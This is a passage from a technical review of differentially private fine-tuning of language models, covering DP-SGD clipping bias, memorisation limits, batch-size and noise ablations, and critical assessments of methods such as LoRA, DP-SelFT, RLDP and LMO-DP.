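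At x = 0, the three gradients are 3, 3 and −9, and their average is −1. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so x rises towards the minimum at 1. With a clipping norm of 1, the gradients become 1, 1 and −1, and their average is +1/3, so x falls. The inner product ⟨∇F, g⟩ in the one-step bound is then negative, and the term that normally lowers the bound on the loss raises it.

Clipped training in this example settles at x = −2.5, where the average loss is 22.1 instead of the minimum of 16. The two similar examples outweigh the unusual one because clipping removes the extra influence its large error would have given it. A larger batch doesn't help, because it only estimates the wrong direction more precisely. A clipping norm of 8 would leave all the gradients at x = 1 intact but also make the noise eight times as large.

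Clipping can also stop training before it reaches the best solution. With two examples at −3 and 3, the clipped gradients cancel for every x between −2 and 2, so training can stop anywhere in that range even though only x = 0 is best.

Chen and colleagues then prove that the problem disappears if the differences between each example's gradient and the true average gradient are symmetric, meaning that a difference in any direction is as likely as an equal difference in the opposite direction. The average clipped gradient then never points against the true gradient. Clipping is also harmless without exact symmetry if, for instance, most examples are already well classified and have gradients scattered evenly around zero, while the rest share a common direction. It does harm when a small group of examples has large gradients that oppose those of a larger group, as in the example with −3, −3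 and 9.

The training progress that the theorem guarantees is proportional to the probability that an example's gradient lies within C/4 of the true one. Private training often uses a clipping norm so small that this is rare. McKenna and colleagues, for example, following earlier advice, checked that their norm clipped most gradients. In such runs the theorem may still rule out a wrong average direction, but it guarantees hardly any progress, so it cannot explain why heavy clipping works as well as it does.

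Chen and colleagues trained models privately on two real datasets and projected the gradients onto random planes. The gradients were lopsided at first but soon became roughly symmetric, which suggests that the bias from clipping is often small. Experiments that run clipping without noise could test whether this holds for language models.

The bias is a property of DP-SGD and its relatives, not of privacy itself, though every private method has to limit each record's influence somehow. Bassily and colleagues did not need clipping because they assumed a known limit on how fast each example's loss can change. Nobody knows such a limit in advance for deep networks, so DP-SGD uses clipping.

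### Rare cases

In the example above, clipping removes the unusual record's influence. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that rare records are difficult for any private method.

In this argument, data is a mixture of many groups, such as species of bird photographed from various angles. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. In a dataset of n examples, some groups will appear exactly once. If the label of such an example can't be worked out from the rest of the data, a model can label it correctly only by memorising it.

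When a group appears only once in the training data, the value of memorising its label depends on how common the group is in the population. A group that makes up about 1/n of the population, where n is the number of training examples, is likely to turn up again, so learning its label improves the model. A group a thousand times rarer almost certainly won't. The two look identical in the training data, so a learner has to memorise both kinds to benefit from the first.

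Feldman states this as an inequality. The expected error of any learning algorithm is at least

opt + τ₁ × (expected number of single-example groups that the model gets wrong on the training data)

where opt is the lowest error any algorithm could achieve. The factor τ₁ is the average true frequency of a group that appeared exactly once. It depends only on n and on how the group frequencies are distributed, and it is large when many groups have frequencies near 1/n.

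When 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the kth most common group is 1/k as common as the first, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. With ten equally common classes, a model that can only guess on these examples gets 90% of them wrong. Its error is then about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, above the best possible error of roughly 15%.

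Differential privacy prevents this kind of memorisation because a model trained with a record must behave almost like a model trained without it. If a model trained without the record would give the right label 10% of the time, then at ε = 1 a model trained with it can do so at most about 27% of the time. At ε = 8, the definition alone allows almost 100%, so it barely limits memorisation by a procedure whose actual privacy loss reaches ε = 8.

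DP-SGD leaks less than its ε guarantee alone would allow. Whether a model labels a record correctly can be used to guess whether it was trained on that record, so Gomez and colleagues' limits on membership attacks also limit memorisation. If a model had a 10% chance of labelling a record correctly without training on it, training on it could raise that chance to at most 61% for their image classifier at ε = 8, and to about 16% at ε = 1. Private models at the looser budgets can therefore memorise rare labels to some extent, but not reliably.

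The restriction weakens when a rare case appears in several records. The guarantee for a group of k records allows a factor of about e^(kε). For three records at ε = 1, this factor is about 20, which is too large to rule out learning a label. Private training should therefore do the most damage to the rarest groups. This agrees with earlier findings, cited by Feldman, that privacy reduces accuracy more for less frequent subgroups.

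The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to fine-tuned language models. It covers classification and averages over many possible learning problems instead of describing one dataset. It also assumes that the learner cannot predict a rare label from anything else it has. Pretraining may already have taught a model about a rare disease or an obscure product, in which case failing to memorise the one record that mentions it does little harm. The loss of utility should therefore be concentrated in facts that appear only in the private data, and experiments on rare facts can test this directly.

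Later work has partly extended the theory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes an information-theoretic proof that learners must memorise single-example groups to be highly accurate, but notes that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples also helps models combine rare features. If so, forbidding memorisation would reduce performance further. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first study to test Feldman's theory on language tasks.

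### A noise floor for DP-SGD

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove a different kind of limit. They consider one pass through the data in M steps, with each record used in exactly one randomly chosen step. An attacker trying to determine whether a particular record was in the data sees every noisy update and knows the clipped gradients of all the other records. Subtracting those gradients leaves M readings of pure noise if the record was absent. If it was present, one of the readings also contains its gradient.

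Measured in units of the noise, a record's gradient can add as much as 1/σ to its reading. The largest of M readings of pure noise is typically no more than about √(2 ln M). If 1/σ is larger than that, the record tends to stand out, and the attacker can find it by looking for the highest reading. Hiding it requires a noise multiplier of at least

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

Below this noise floor, the best attack is guaranteed to do much better than chance. Random guessing gives false-positive and false-negative rates that add up to 1. For M = 1,000, the floor is 0.27, and with less noise the best attack brings that sum down to 0.55 or lower. The floor falls as steps are added, because the record could be in any one of them, but it falls very slowly and is still about 0.17 for 23 million steps. The same floor applies when each record instead enters each batch independently, as in step 1 of DP-SGD, although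 the attacker's guaranteed advantage is about a third smaller because some records are never used.

The floor matters less for fine-tuning than the paper's title suggests, because standard accounting already requires more noise at the usual privacy budgets. Ertan and van Dijk calculated ε with noise exactly at the floor and found values well above 10 in every configuration. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, ε was at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25. A team aiming for ε = 8 would therefore need more noise than the floor. The RoBERTa-Large runs at ε = 1 used noise multipliers of 1.88 and 3.63.

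The theorem also does not by itself imply any loss of accuracy, because it concerns the noise multiplier, whereas learning depends on the noise-batch ratio. The paper's experiments did find a loss. On AG News, a news topic classification task, a model with 136 million weights scored 91.4% without clipping or noise and 82.6% with noise at the floor, after 25 passes with batches of 128. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding scores for an image classifier were 82.2% and 43.4%.

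Much of that loss seems to come from the set-up. On CIFAR-10, larger batches cut the gap from 39 points at batch size 128 to 18 at 512 and 6 at 4,096, though the scores without noise also fell. The researchers chose the optimiser settings on runs without privacy and reused them for the private runs, adjusting only the clipping norm. This tends to make private training look worse. Accuracy on AG News was erratic, at 75% after one pass, 54% after ten and 83% after 25.

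More passes over the data can only reveal more to the attacker, so the floor also applies to longer runs, but nobody has worked out how much higher it should be for them. The analysis assumes an attacker who sees the updates during training, whereas in most fine-tuning an attacker would see only the final weights of the released model. Ertan and van Dijk therefore attribute the limit to the assumptions about the attacker rather than to DP-SGD itself. Assuming a weaker attacker could allow less noise, but the guarantee would then not cover one who had watched the training.

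## Experiments that separate clipping, noise and batch size

Ablations, experiments that change one part of a method at a time, show that clipping alone usually reduces a language model's utility only slightly, and that most of the loss appears once training adds noise. The loss from noise depends heavily on the batch size. In *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (Anil, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), increasing the batch from about 33,000 examples to about two million during private pretraining raised the model's accuracy from 38.5% to 60.5% at the same ε.

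### Clipping without noise

The utility lost to clipping is the gap between ordinary training and a clipping-only run, which adds no noise. The further loss from noise is the gap between that run and full DP-SGD.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared matched ordinary, clipping-only and DP-SGD runs on four models, including VaultGemma 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Clipping generally preserved task performance, while DP-SGD at ε = 5 lowered it more, by amounts that varied by model. However, clipping could not replace noise as a protection, because it made planted text harder to extract from only some of the models.

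*Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) tracked validation loss while fine-tuning RoBERTa-Base on SST-2 with clipping norms of 0.1, 1 and 10, and with automatic clipping, which rescales every gradient to nearly the same length. In all four set-ups, DP-SGD had a higher loss than clipping without noise at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400. The difference was largest at step 50 or 100 and then narrowed, so part of the harm from noise is that it slows training. The paper does not conclude that noise causes most of the final gap, since clipping may contribute too.

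Clipping also doesn't seem to explain why private training from scratch favours small models. When McKenna and colleagues clipped gradients but added no noise, increasing compute raised the best model size and the number of training tokens in roughly equal proportion, as in ordinary training.

Noise accounts for most of the loss in these results, but they don't give a reliable percentage because its share depends on the clipping norm, the batch size and when training stops.

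### Noise without clipping

Noise without clipping is harder to test, because DP-SGD sets the size of the noise from the clipping norm. An experiment can copy the noise from the matching DP-SGD run, but that noise does less damage without clipping because the gradients are longer. In the earlier example with three gradients, the noise on each coordinate of the average was 0.33, which is 18% of the length of the average gradient before clipping (1.87) and 61% of its length after clipping (0.54). Clipping therefore makes the noise in a private run more damaging, so the losses from a clipping-only run and a noise-only run need not add up to the loss from DP-SGD.

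*Is Privacy Noise Helpful Regularization or Harmful Optimization Noise*, a course report by Tao from Wisconsin, compares all four conditions on Qwen2.5-7B, but its noise-only result cannot be right as described. That run uses a clipping norm of a million so that clipping almost never happens. By the report's formula, the noise on the summed gradient would then have a standard deviation of a million, which would destroy the model. Yet the report gives an accuracy of 80.7%, against 82.6% for ordinary training. It also doesn't name its dataset. It finds that clipping lowers accuracy by less than a point and strong noise lowers it by several, which agrees with the better-documented experiments but adds little to them.

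### The clipping norm

The noise in DP-SGD is proportional to the clipping norm C. When C is larger than most gradient norms, lowering it reduces the noise and barely changes the signal. When C is smaller than nearly all of them, nearly every gradient is clipped to length C, so lowering C further shrinks signal and noise equally and makes the update smaller without changing its direction. A higher learning rate can make up for this, and Ponomareva and colleagues note that dividing C by k and multiplying the learning rate by k leaves the step unchanged. Adam does most of this rescaling automatically.

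Clipping-only runs are a practical way to find a good norm. *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (2022), a study of image models, recommends this procedure:

1. Fix the learning rate and set the noise to zero.
2. Train with a range of clipping norms and find the smallest one that keeps accuracy close to that of ordinary training.
3. Use that norm and set the noise multiplier to meet the privacy budget.

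Much smaller clipping norms also worked if the learning rate rose to match, but training became less stable. The paper warns that the sweep, like any tuning on sensitive data, leaks some information.

*Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) used the same idea for SwiftKey, Microsoft's phone keyboard. Without noise, the model got worse when the clipping norm fell below 0.001 and hardly improved when it rose above 0.1. The team chose a norm of 0.01.

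Results from fine-tuning also favour small clipping norms. Li and colleagues got their best models with a norm small enough to clip almost every gradient throughout training, and settled on 0.1. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025), which trains LoRA parameters across many devices, varied the norm from 0.1 to 1.0 at ε = 15, and larger norms gave higher loss. The best value was the smallest one tested, so an even smaller norm might have done better.

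A clipping norm that works in one paper may be far too large or too small in another, because gradient length depends on the model, the loss and the number of trained weights. Anil and colleagues' best clipping norm for BERT-Large was about 0.003.

### The learning rate and the number of steps

Li and colleagues' best private runs on E2E combined large batches with large learning rates. Earlier work on private image classifiers had suggested that multiplying the batch size and the learning rate by the same factor should leave performance almost unchanged. But in the E2E runs, which all made the same number of passes through the data, small values of both did considerably worse.

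More noise requires a lower learning rate. In McKenna and colleagues' experiments, the best rate with clipping and no noise was the same for every model size, and it fell gradually as they added noise. This fits the one-step bound, in which the penalty from noise grows with the square of the learning rate. High learning rates still work well for private fine-tuning, probably because large batches reduce the noise and a fixed number of passes over the data leaves few updates, so each has to move the weights further.

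For a fixed number of passes through the data, larger batches mean fewer updates. Li and colleagues attribute nearly all the difficulty of choosing a batch size to this trade-off. When they fixed the number of updates instead, larger batches almost always gave better results.

The best number of steps also varies with the amount of data. McKenna and colleagues found that training from scratch usually worked best with around 10,000 steps. At ε = 1, they estimate that the optimum rises from 1,800 steps with 100,000 sequences to 9,600 with ten million. Fine-tuning can use far fewer steps. Li and colleagues' ablations on SST-2 used about 200, from three passes over the data with batches of 1,024. McKenna and colleagues also found that the loss was more sensitive to batch size than to the number of steps or model size.

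### Two million examples in a batch

Anil and colleagues pretrained BERT-Large, which has 340 million weights, on Wikipedia and books. The losses are larger than in fine-tuning because the model was trained from scratch. The score is the percentage of masked words that the model fills in correctly. Every private run took 20,000 steps.

| Batch size | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.08 | 33.2% |
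| 65,536 | 10.6 | 42.9% |
| 32,768 | 5.36 | 38.5% |
| 2,097,152 | 5.36 | 60.5% |
| 32,768 | Non-private | About 70% |

Making the batch 64 times larger gained 22 points at the same privacy budget, while loosening the budget tenfold gained less than ten. The remaining gap of about ten points may be partly due to tuning, because the researchers chose their settings at the smallest batch size and reused them for the others.

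At the largest batch size, the private run's 20,000 steps amount to about 121 passes through the 346 million training examples. The ordinary model reached 70% in 14,063 steps, or about 1.3 passes. The private run processed some 90 times as many examples and still performed worse.

Anil and colleagues also measured the length of the summed gradient relative to the noise. Larger batches raised this ratio throughout training, but it fell over time because the gradients got shorter. Increasing the batch size from 262,144 to 1,048,576 over 7,500 steps therefore used 14% fewer examples without losing accuracy.

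### Why large batches help despite their privacy cost

*Subsampling is not Magic* (Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela, 2024) explains why larger batches help even though they require a larger noise multiplier. It splits the random error in each update into two parts. One comes from using a sample instead of the whole dataset, and it always falls as the batch grows. The other comes from the added noise and depends on the noise multiplier divided by the sampling rate.

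As the number of steps grows without limit, the noise multiplier provably rises in exact proportion to the sampling rate, so the error from the added noise no longer depends on the batch size. In calculations with fewer steps, the multiplier rises more slowly than the sampling rate, so a larger batch reduces both this error and the error from sampling the batch.

The table gives approximate values for a dataset of 100,000 records and a run of 1,000 steps, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

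| Batch size | Passes through the data | Noise multiplier | Noise-batch ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 12 | 0.0012 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 118 | 0.0012 |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 examples removes more than three quarters of the noise on the average gradient. Going from 1,000 to the full dataset removes less than a fifth of what remains and takes a hundred times the computation. Ponomareva and colleagues' rule, N√(ε/T), puts the point of diminishing returns at about 3,000 examples here. In every case Räisä and colleagues studied, sampling less of the data in each step worsened the trade-off between privacy and utility, and its only benefit was saving computation.

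Once the noise-batch ratio has flattened out, larger batches reduce only the sampling error, which in private language modelling is usually tiny compared with the noise. Most of the practical benefit of large batches therefore comes before the ratio flattens.

McKenna and colleagues tested the effect of sampling error by fixing the noise-batch ratio and changing only the batch size. They trained BertTiny for 128,000 steps with batches of 128 to 8,192. Larger batches did better, up to about 2,048, when there was very little noise, but smaller batches did better when there was more. In one comparison, the model trained with batches of 128 correctly filled in 43.6% of masked words, compared with 36.7% for the model trained with batches of 8,192.

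The researchers found the same pattern after retuning the learning rate and in a separate code base, but could not explain it. It was weaker in BertLarge, where it appeared only at the highest noise level. The result means that the noise-batch ratio doesn't capture everything about how noise affects learning. It is not a reason to use small batches in practice, because at a fixed ε a smaller batch would also have a higher ratio.

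*How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning* gives a rough guide to the best batch size. In its language-modelling experiments, the noise vector at the best batch sizes was 0.7 to 2.4 times as long as the clipping norm. If the two are equal and the noise multiplier is 1, the batch size is the square root of the number of trained weights: 1,000 for a million weights and about 32,000 for a billion. The figure for a billion weights is an extrapolation, since the paper's language model had only about 30 million.

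Changing the batch size at a fixed ε can also change the actual privacy protection. McKenna and colleagues calculated that, at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁸, runs with different batch sizes can have nearly the same loss but differ substantially in how well an attacker could tell whether a record was in the training data.

### Private models that beat ordinary ones

Noise sometimes appears to improve a model. In *LLM-CEG*, Mivule (2026) fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, a compressed GPT-2 with 82 million weights, for ten passes over 300 synthetic sentences about patients. On 50 general, non-clinical sentences, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 180, while the private models had perplexities of 120 at ε = 8, 121 at ε = 2 and 122 at ε = 0.5. Mivule suggests that the noise acts as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely.

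The ordinary model had overfitted. Its training loss had fallen to 0.29 in the second pass and 0.15 in the tenth, by which time it had memorised much of a small, repetitive dataset and lost some of its general English. The private models probably kept more of their English because they changed less. Tightening ε sixteenfold moved their perplexity by only about two points, which is consistent with all three staying close to the pretrained model.

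In addition, the models were learning patient sentences rather than general English. Mivule's tables allow a rough estimate of each model's loss on new patient sentences, found by adding its training loss to the difference in loss between training sentences and unseen ones. The estimates are about 0.45 for the ordinary model, 1.1 at ε = 8 and 6.1 at ε = 0.5. The ordinary model, though overfitted, was still the best of the four at this task, and the most private one had learned very little.

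A fair baseline would be an ordinary model trained only until its loss on held-out patient sentences stops falling, perhaps after a pass or two. The study also needed a score for DistilGPT-2 before fine-tuning. If that score were about 120 as well, private training would have preserved the model's general ability without improving it, and skipping fine-tuning would have done the same with perfect privacy. To attribute the result to noise, the study would need a run with clipping alone, since clipping also limits how much a few examples can change the weights. Mivule froze the models' embeddings, the weights that represent individual tokens, to make the models compatible with the DP software. If the ordinary model's embeddings were not frozen, that difference could explain part of the result.

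Tao reports a smaller gain from mild noise on the smallest training set, 78.4% accuracy against 77.2%, but the results varied by more than that between random seeds.

### Interactions and model size

The harm from noise can also depend on settings unrelated to privacy. Many layers in BERT normalise their output, so scaling up their weights shrinks the gradients without changing the output. Anil and colleagues found that noise tends to make these weights larger over time, and training becomes ineffective. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. Their best run used the strongest value they tried. Someone running an ablation with the weight decay of ordinary training would have attributed to noise a loss that stronger weight decay could largely prevent.

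Tuning complicates every ablation of DP-SGD. Settings shared by all the runs will suit some better than others, but if researchers tune each run separately, the runs differ in more than the part under study. Reporting both is a sensible compromise, but it multiplies the compute required, and published ablations usually report only one.

Most of the evidence also comes from small models. Even the models in the 2026 comparison of ordinary, clipping-only and DP-SGD training have only one or two billion weights, far fewer than those in wide use in December 2026. The balance between clipping and noise could differ in larger models. Testing this would take a lot of computation, because a clipping-only run needs a separate gradient for every example and so takes nearly as much computation as a private run.

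## Trials of methods meant to close the gap

If noise causes most of the utility gap, reducing the noise or its effect on the model should narrow the gap. Researchers have tried training fewer weights, adjusting the clipping norm during the run, changing the kind of noise, and learning from private data without gradients. Most of the credible gains are at most a few percentage points. The largest reported gain, from 51% to 92% accuracy on film reviews, was probably measured against a badly tuned baseline. The largest models in the results below have about seven billion weights, far fewer than models widely used in December 2026.

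### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The one-step bound suggests that training fewer weights should lose less utility. Researchers usually test this with LoRA, and the results are mixed.

Sha and colleagues compared private LoRA with full private fine-tuning on 1,024 examples of MNLI at ε = 5. LoRA scored higher on RoBERTa-Large, with 79.8% against 77.7%, but much lower on the similarly sized OPT-350M, with 36.1%, barely better than guessing, against 47.5%. On OPT-350M, LoRA did worse in all twelve comparisons, which covered four tasks at three privacy budgets.

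On RoBERTa-Large, LoRA did worse relative to full fine-tuning as the noise increased. Averaged over the four tasks, LoRA was 0.9 points better at ε = 10, level at ε = 5 and 1.7 points worse at ε = 1. If the number of noisy weights were the main problem, LoRA should have helped most at ε = 1, where the noise was greatest. Full fine-tuning also beat LoRA at every privacy budget when Kunwar and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the Enron emails and on newspaper text.

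Tuning could explain part of this pattern. Sha and colleagues used the same clipping norm, batch size and number of steps for every model and method. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that reusing one clipping norm and batch size across tasks can lower performance, especially when moving between loose and tight privacy budgets.

Tuning has changed comparisons like this before. In 2021, better settings improved full private fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Base on MNLI enough to eliminate LoRA's 30-point lead. LoRA still needs less memory, because clipping requires a separate gradient for each example and LoRA's gradients are far smaller.

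### Tensor-train LoRA

Kunwar and colleagues trained even fewer numbers than LoRA does. In GPT-2's attention layers, the matrix that LoRA adds has 768 rows and 2,304 columns, or about 1.8 million entries. At rank 2, ordinary LoRA represents it with 6,144 numbers. Tensor-train LoRA splits the dimensions into small factors (768 = 64 × 4 × 3 and 2,304 = 64 × 4 × 3 × 3) and stores one small block of numbers for each of the seven factors. To compute an entry of the full matrix, it picks one small matrix from each block and multiplies the seven together. At rank 2, the blocks hold 324 numbers in total.

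Across eight ranks, this method trained an average of 65,600 parameters in the whole model, compared with 497,700 for LoRA. It did better than LoRA at every privacy budget. At ε = 5, its perplexity was 24.99 on Enron and 48.71 on Penn Treebank, compared with 26.44 and 53.81 for LoRA.

The gap between private and ordinary training on Enron also narrowed, from 7.65 points of perplexity with LoRA to 4.85 with the tensor-train model. But nearly half of the narrowing came from a worse score in ordinary training, 20.14 instead of 18.79. The private tensor-train model was 10.7 points behind ordinary full fine-tuning, about as far behind as private full fine-tuning.

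The learning rate for tensor-train LoRA was 60 times the rate for LoRA, so LoRA might have done better with a higher rate. The comparison with full fine-tuning is also hard to reconcile with the dimension argument. Private perplexity was almost the same on Enron whether 65,600 or 124 million parameters were trained, and it differed by less than a point on Penn Treebank. Something else, such as the small batch size of 32, probably limited these runs.

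### Noise in a few directions only

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DP-SFT, which keeps all the weights trainable but adds noise only in the directions that matter for the task. DP-SFT first fine-tunes the whole model for one pass with DP-SGD and saves the weights at regular intervals. It then subtracts the starting weights from each saved copy and uses singular value decomposition to find the k directions that account for most of the change.

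The second stage reduces each example's gradient to k numbers, one per direction. It clips these numbers, adds noise, and converts the result back into an update for the full model. With a billion weights and 100 directions, the noise vector would be about 3,000 times shorter than in ordinary DP-SGD. The two stages share the privacy budget, but finding the directions uses none of it because it relies only on weights that are already differentially private.

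Zheng and colleagues report performance close to that of non-private fine-tuning. One reason to expect a smaller benefit than the reduction in noise suggests is that the saved weights come from a noisy run over the full model, so some of the chosen directions may reflect the noise instead of the task. Zheng and colleagues suggest avoiding this by finding the directions on public or related data, without using any of the privacy budget.

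The other reason is theoretical. A small subspace works well when a few directions carry nearly all of the signal. Li, Liu and colleagues' theorem on concentrated gradients implies that plain DP-SGD shouldn't suffer much from the model's size under that condition either, because noise outside the subspace is then fairly harmless.

### Layers that tolerate noise

Sha and colleagues' own method, DP-SelFT, addresses a different cause of utility loss, the damage noisy updates do to what the model learned in pretraining. Some layers may withstand this damage better than others, so the method searches for a good set of layers to train and freezes the rest.

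1. Ask a commercial language model for many texts of the right kind, with generic prompts such as "write a movie review". This step uses no private data.
2. Let each private record vote for the generated text closest to it in meaning. Add noise to the vote counts, keep the texts with the most votes, and label them by a second noisy vote. This step uses ε = 0.3 of the budget.
3. For each candidate set of layers, briefly train a copy of the model on some of the labelled texts and test it on the rest. During this training, disturb the updates in the most harmful direction, by an amount that matches the noise in DP-SGD.
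4. Choose the set with the best test score and fine-tune those layers on the private data with the rest of the budget.

The table shows accuracy on MNLI at ε = 5.

| Method | RoBERTa-Large | OPT-350M |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 77.7 | 47.5 |
| LoRA | 79.8 | 36.1 |
| Selected layers | 79.7 | 54.4 |
| LoRA on selected layers | 80.5 | 38.8 |

The worst-case disturbance in step 3 is essential. On RoBERTa-Large, choosing layers by training without noise gave 73.7% accuracy, four points below training the whole model. Using random noise gave 74.5%, and using the worst-case disturbance gave 79.7%. These results support the idea that the choice of layers has to take noise into account, though they come from one model and one task.

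On RoBERTa-Large, the improvement over LoRA, the best simple method, is only 0.7 points. All the MNLI scores are multiples of 0.1, which suggests a test set of 1,000 questions. The sampling error on each score would then be about 1.3 points, so the lead over LoRA could be chance. The 6.9-point gain on OPT-350M is too large to be chance. These comparisons include no non-private scores, so they show how the private methods rank but not how much of the utility gap remains.

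### Clipping norms that change during training

Gradients tend to shrink as training goes on, so a clipping norm that suits the first steps may be too large later and add unnecessary noise. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* describes seven methods that adjust the norm. Some lower it on a schedule, and others estimate typical gradient lengths from public data or noisy statistics of the private data. *GeoClip* changes the coordinate system instead, so that clipping and noise fit the overall shape of the gradients.

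An adaptive clipping method needs to know how long the gradients are, and measuring that on private data usually uses some of the privacy budget. *SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures it without using any extra budget. If a gradient has length 0.5 and the clipping norm is 1, there is room to add entries with a combined length of up to 0.87. SlaClip uses this room for entries that encode the gradient's length. The extended vector stays within the clipping norm, so the usual noise protects the added entries too. Summing these entries over the batch gives a noisy estimate of the distribution of gradient lengths, which the method uses to set the next clipping norm.

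Zou and colleagues report that the method achieved the best or second-best private accuracy in every setting they tested and was less sensitive to the initial clipping norm. It may help language models less, because the small clipping norms that suit private fine-tuning clip almost every gradient and leave no room for the code.

### A learned controller

*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* introduces RLDP, which trains a second, smaller neural network during fine-tuning to make these choices. In the best runs, about every hundred steps, this controller sets a separate clipping norm for each pair of LoRA matrices and adjusts the noise multiplier. Its reward is the improvement in perplexity per unit of privacy budget used.

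The paper reports that RLDP beat the best of seven private baselines in 40 out of 40 settings, but its table has 20 results, one for each of the four models at each of five privacy budgets. The reported average reduction in perplexity, 5.4%, is correct for those 20 but depends heavily on GPT-2, the smallest model, for which RLDP lowered perplexity by 8% to 30%. The average reduction for the two Llama models and Mistral-7B was 1.8%.

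The task also left little room for improvement. The training text is hospital records turned into sentences by a template, such as "gender is Male", and the best baseline for Mistral-7B already had a perplexity of 1.13 at ε = 8, where 1 would be perfect prediction. There is no non-private run, so the remaining gap is unknown. The researchers tried 96 configurations of RLDP's controller but fixed the baselines' clipping norm at 1.0 wherever the method allowed it.

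A more serious problem is that RLDP may not provide the privacy it reports. The controller's inputs include the loss and the gradient lengths before noise is added, so the settings it chooses can reveal something about the private records, and the stated ε doesn't cover this. RLDP also clips each pair of LoRA matrices separately and, by the paper's formula, adds noise of σ times that pair's clipping norm. In He and colleagues' method for GPT-3, the noise on each of K separately clipped pieces was √K times larger, because one record can affect all the pieces. Without that factor, RLDP adds too little noise for its stated ε, which alone could explain a better perplexity.

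The results for the seven baselines are clearer than those for RLDP. Plain private LoRA with a fixed clipping norm was the strongest baseline in most settings, ahead of five published adaptive clipping methods.

### A different kind of noise

*LMO-DP* (Yang, Mohammady and colleagues, 2024) replaced the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The scale of the noise is itself random, drawn from a weighted mixture of three standard distributions. Before training, a search picks the mixture that distorts the gradients least for the chosen privacy budget.

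The reported gains are very large when the privacy budget is small. On SST-2 at ε = 0.3 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, RoBERTa-Large reached 92.2% with the new noise and 50.9%, no better than guessing, with Li and colleagues' version of DP-SGD. Ordinary training reached 96.2%. At ε = 3, the new noise gave 93.9% and DP-SGD gave 91.1%.

Other results suggest that Yang and colleagues' baselines were badly tuned. Sha and colleagues' plain private fine-tuning of the same model scored 93.0% on SST-2 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with only 1,024 training examples. Yang and colleagues got a lower score from their baseline even at ε = 3 and with the full training set of about 67,000 examples. They also tested private LoRA, which scored 51.3% at ε = 3, whereas the 2021 paper that introduced the method reported about 93% at ε = 1.

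The very small δ does not explain the difference at ε = 3. By the standard formula for Gaussian noise, ε = 3 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ requires only a little over half as much noise as ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵. The budget of ε = 0.3 requires about five times as much noise as ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵, but Yang and colleagues had 65 times as many examples as Sha and colleagues, which should more than offset the extra noise. A tuned Gaussian baseline would therefore probably score far above chance at ε = 0.3, though this would need a direct test.

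The text-generation results also have a weak non-private baseline. On E2E, GPT-2 with the new noise scored a BLEU of 53.5 at ε = 0.18, close to the 54.3 that Yang and colleagues got without privacy. But Li and colleagues' private GPT-2 scored 63.2 at ε = 8, higher than that non-private run.

The privacy guarantee is also in doubt. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers noise added to a single number, but a gradient for RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of numbers. *Lap2*, a later study of Laplace noise for private training, explains why it is difficult to extend the guarantee to a whole gradient. Laplace noise normally has to be scaled to the sum of the absolute changes in all the coordinates, and for a vector with d coordinates that sum can be √d times the vector's Euclidean length. For RoBERTa-Large, √d is about 19,000. If the guarantee for one number doesn't carry over to the whole gradient,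 the true ε is higher than the stated one, and Laplace and Gaussian noise were not compared at equal privacy.

### Noise that cancels over time

DP-SGD draws independent noise at every step, and the final weights contain the sum of all of it. With correlated noise, each step's noise partly cancels the noise from earlier steps. If every step adds new noise and subtracts 90% of the noise drawn in the step before, the total left after a long run is about a tenth of what independent noise would leave. An attacker who sees every update can undo some of the cancelling, so each draw has to be about 2.3 times larger to give the same protection to a record that appears in one step. With these larger draws, the final weights contain about 23% as much noise as they would with independent noise.

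This benefit shrinks as records take part in more steps, and the same calculation gives no saving if every record takes part in every step. Private fine-tuning tends to work best with large batches, and many private datasets are small, so each record recurs many times. In Sha and colleagues' runs, an average example took part in about 62 of the 1,000 steps. Random sampling also adds privacy protection when the noise is independent, but the simplest analyses of correlated noise don't count this effect.

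Correlated noise suits Google's keyboard models better because each phone rarely takes part in training, but Google's live tests don't show how much the noise helped.

### Learning without private gradients

Instead of adding noise to gradients, developers can generate synthetic text from private records once, with a privacy guarantee, and then train on it without noise as often as necessary. The guarantee doesn't weaken with more training steps or a larger model. The utility loss comes instead from differences between the synthetic text and the real records.

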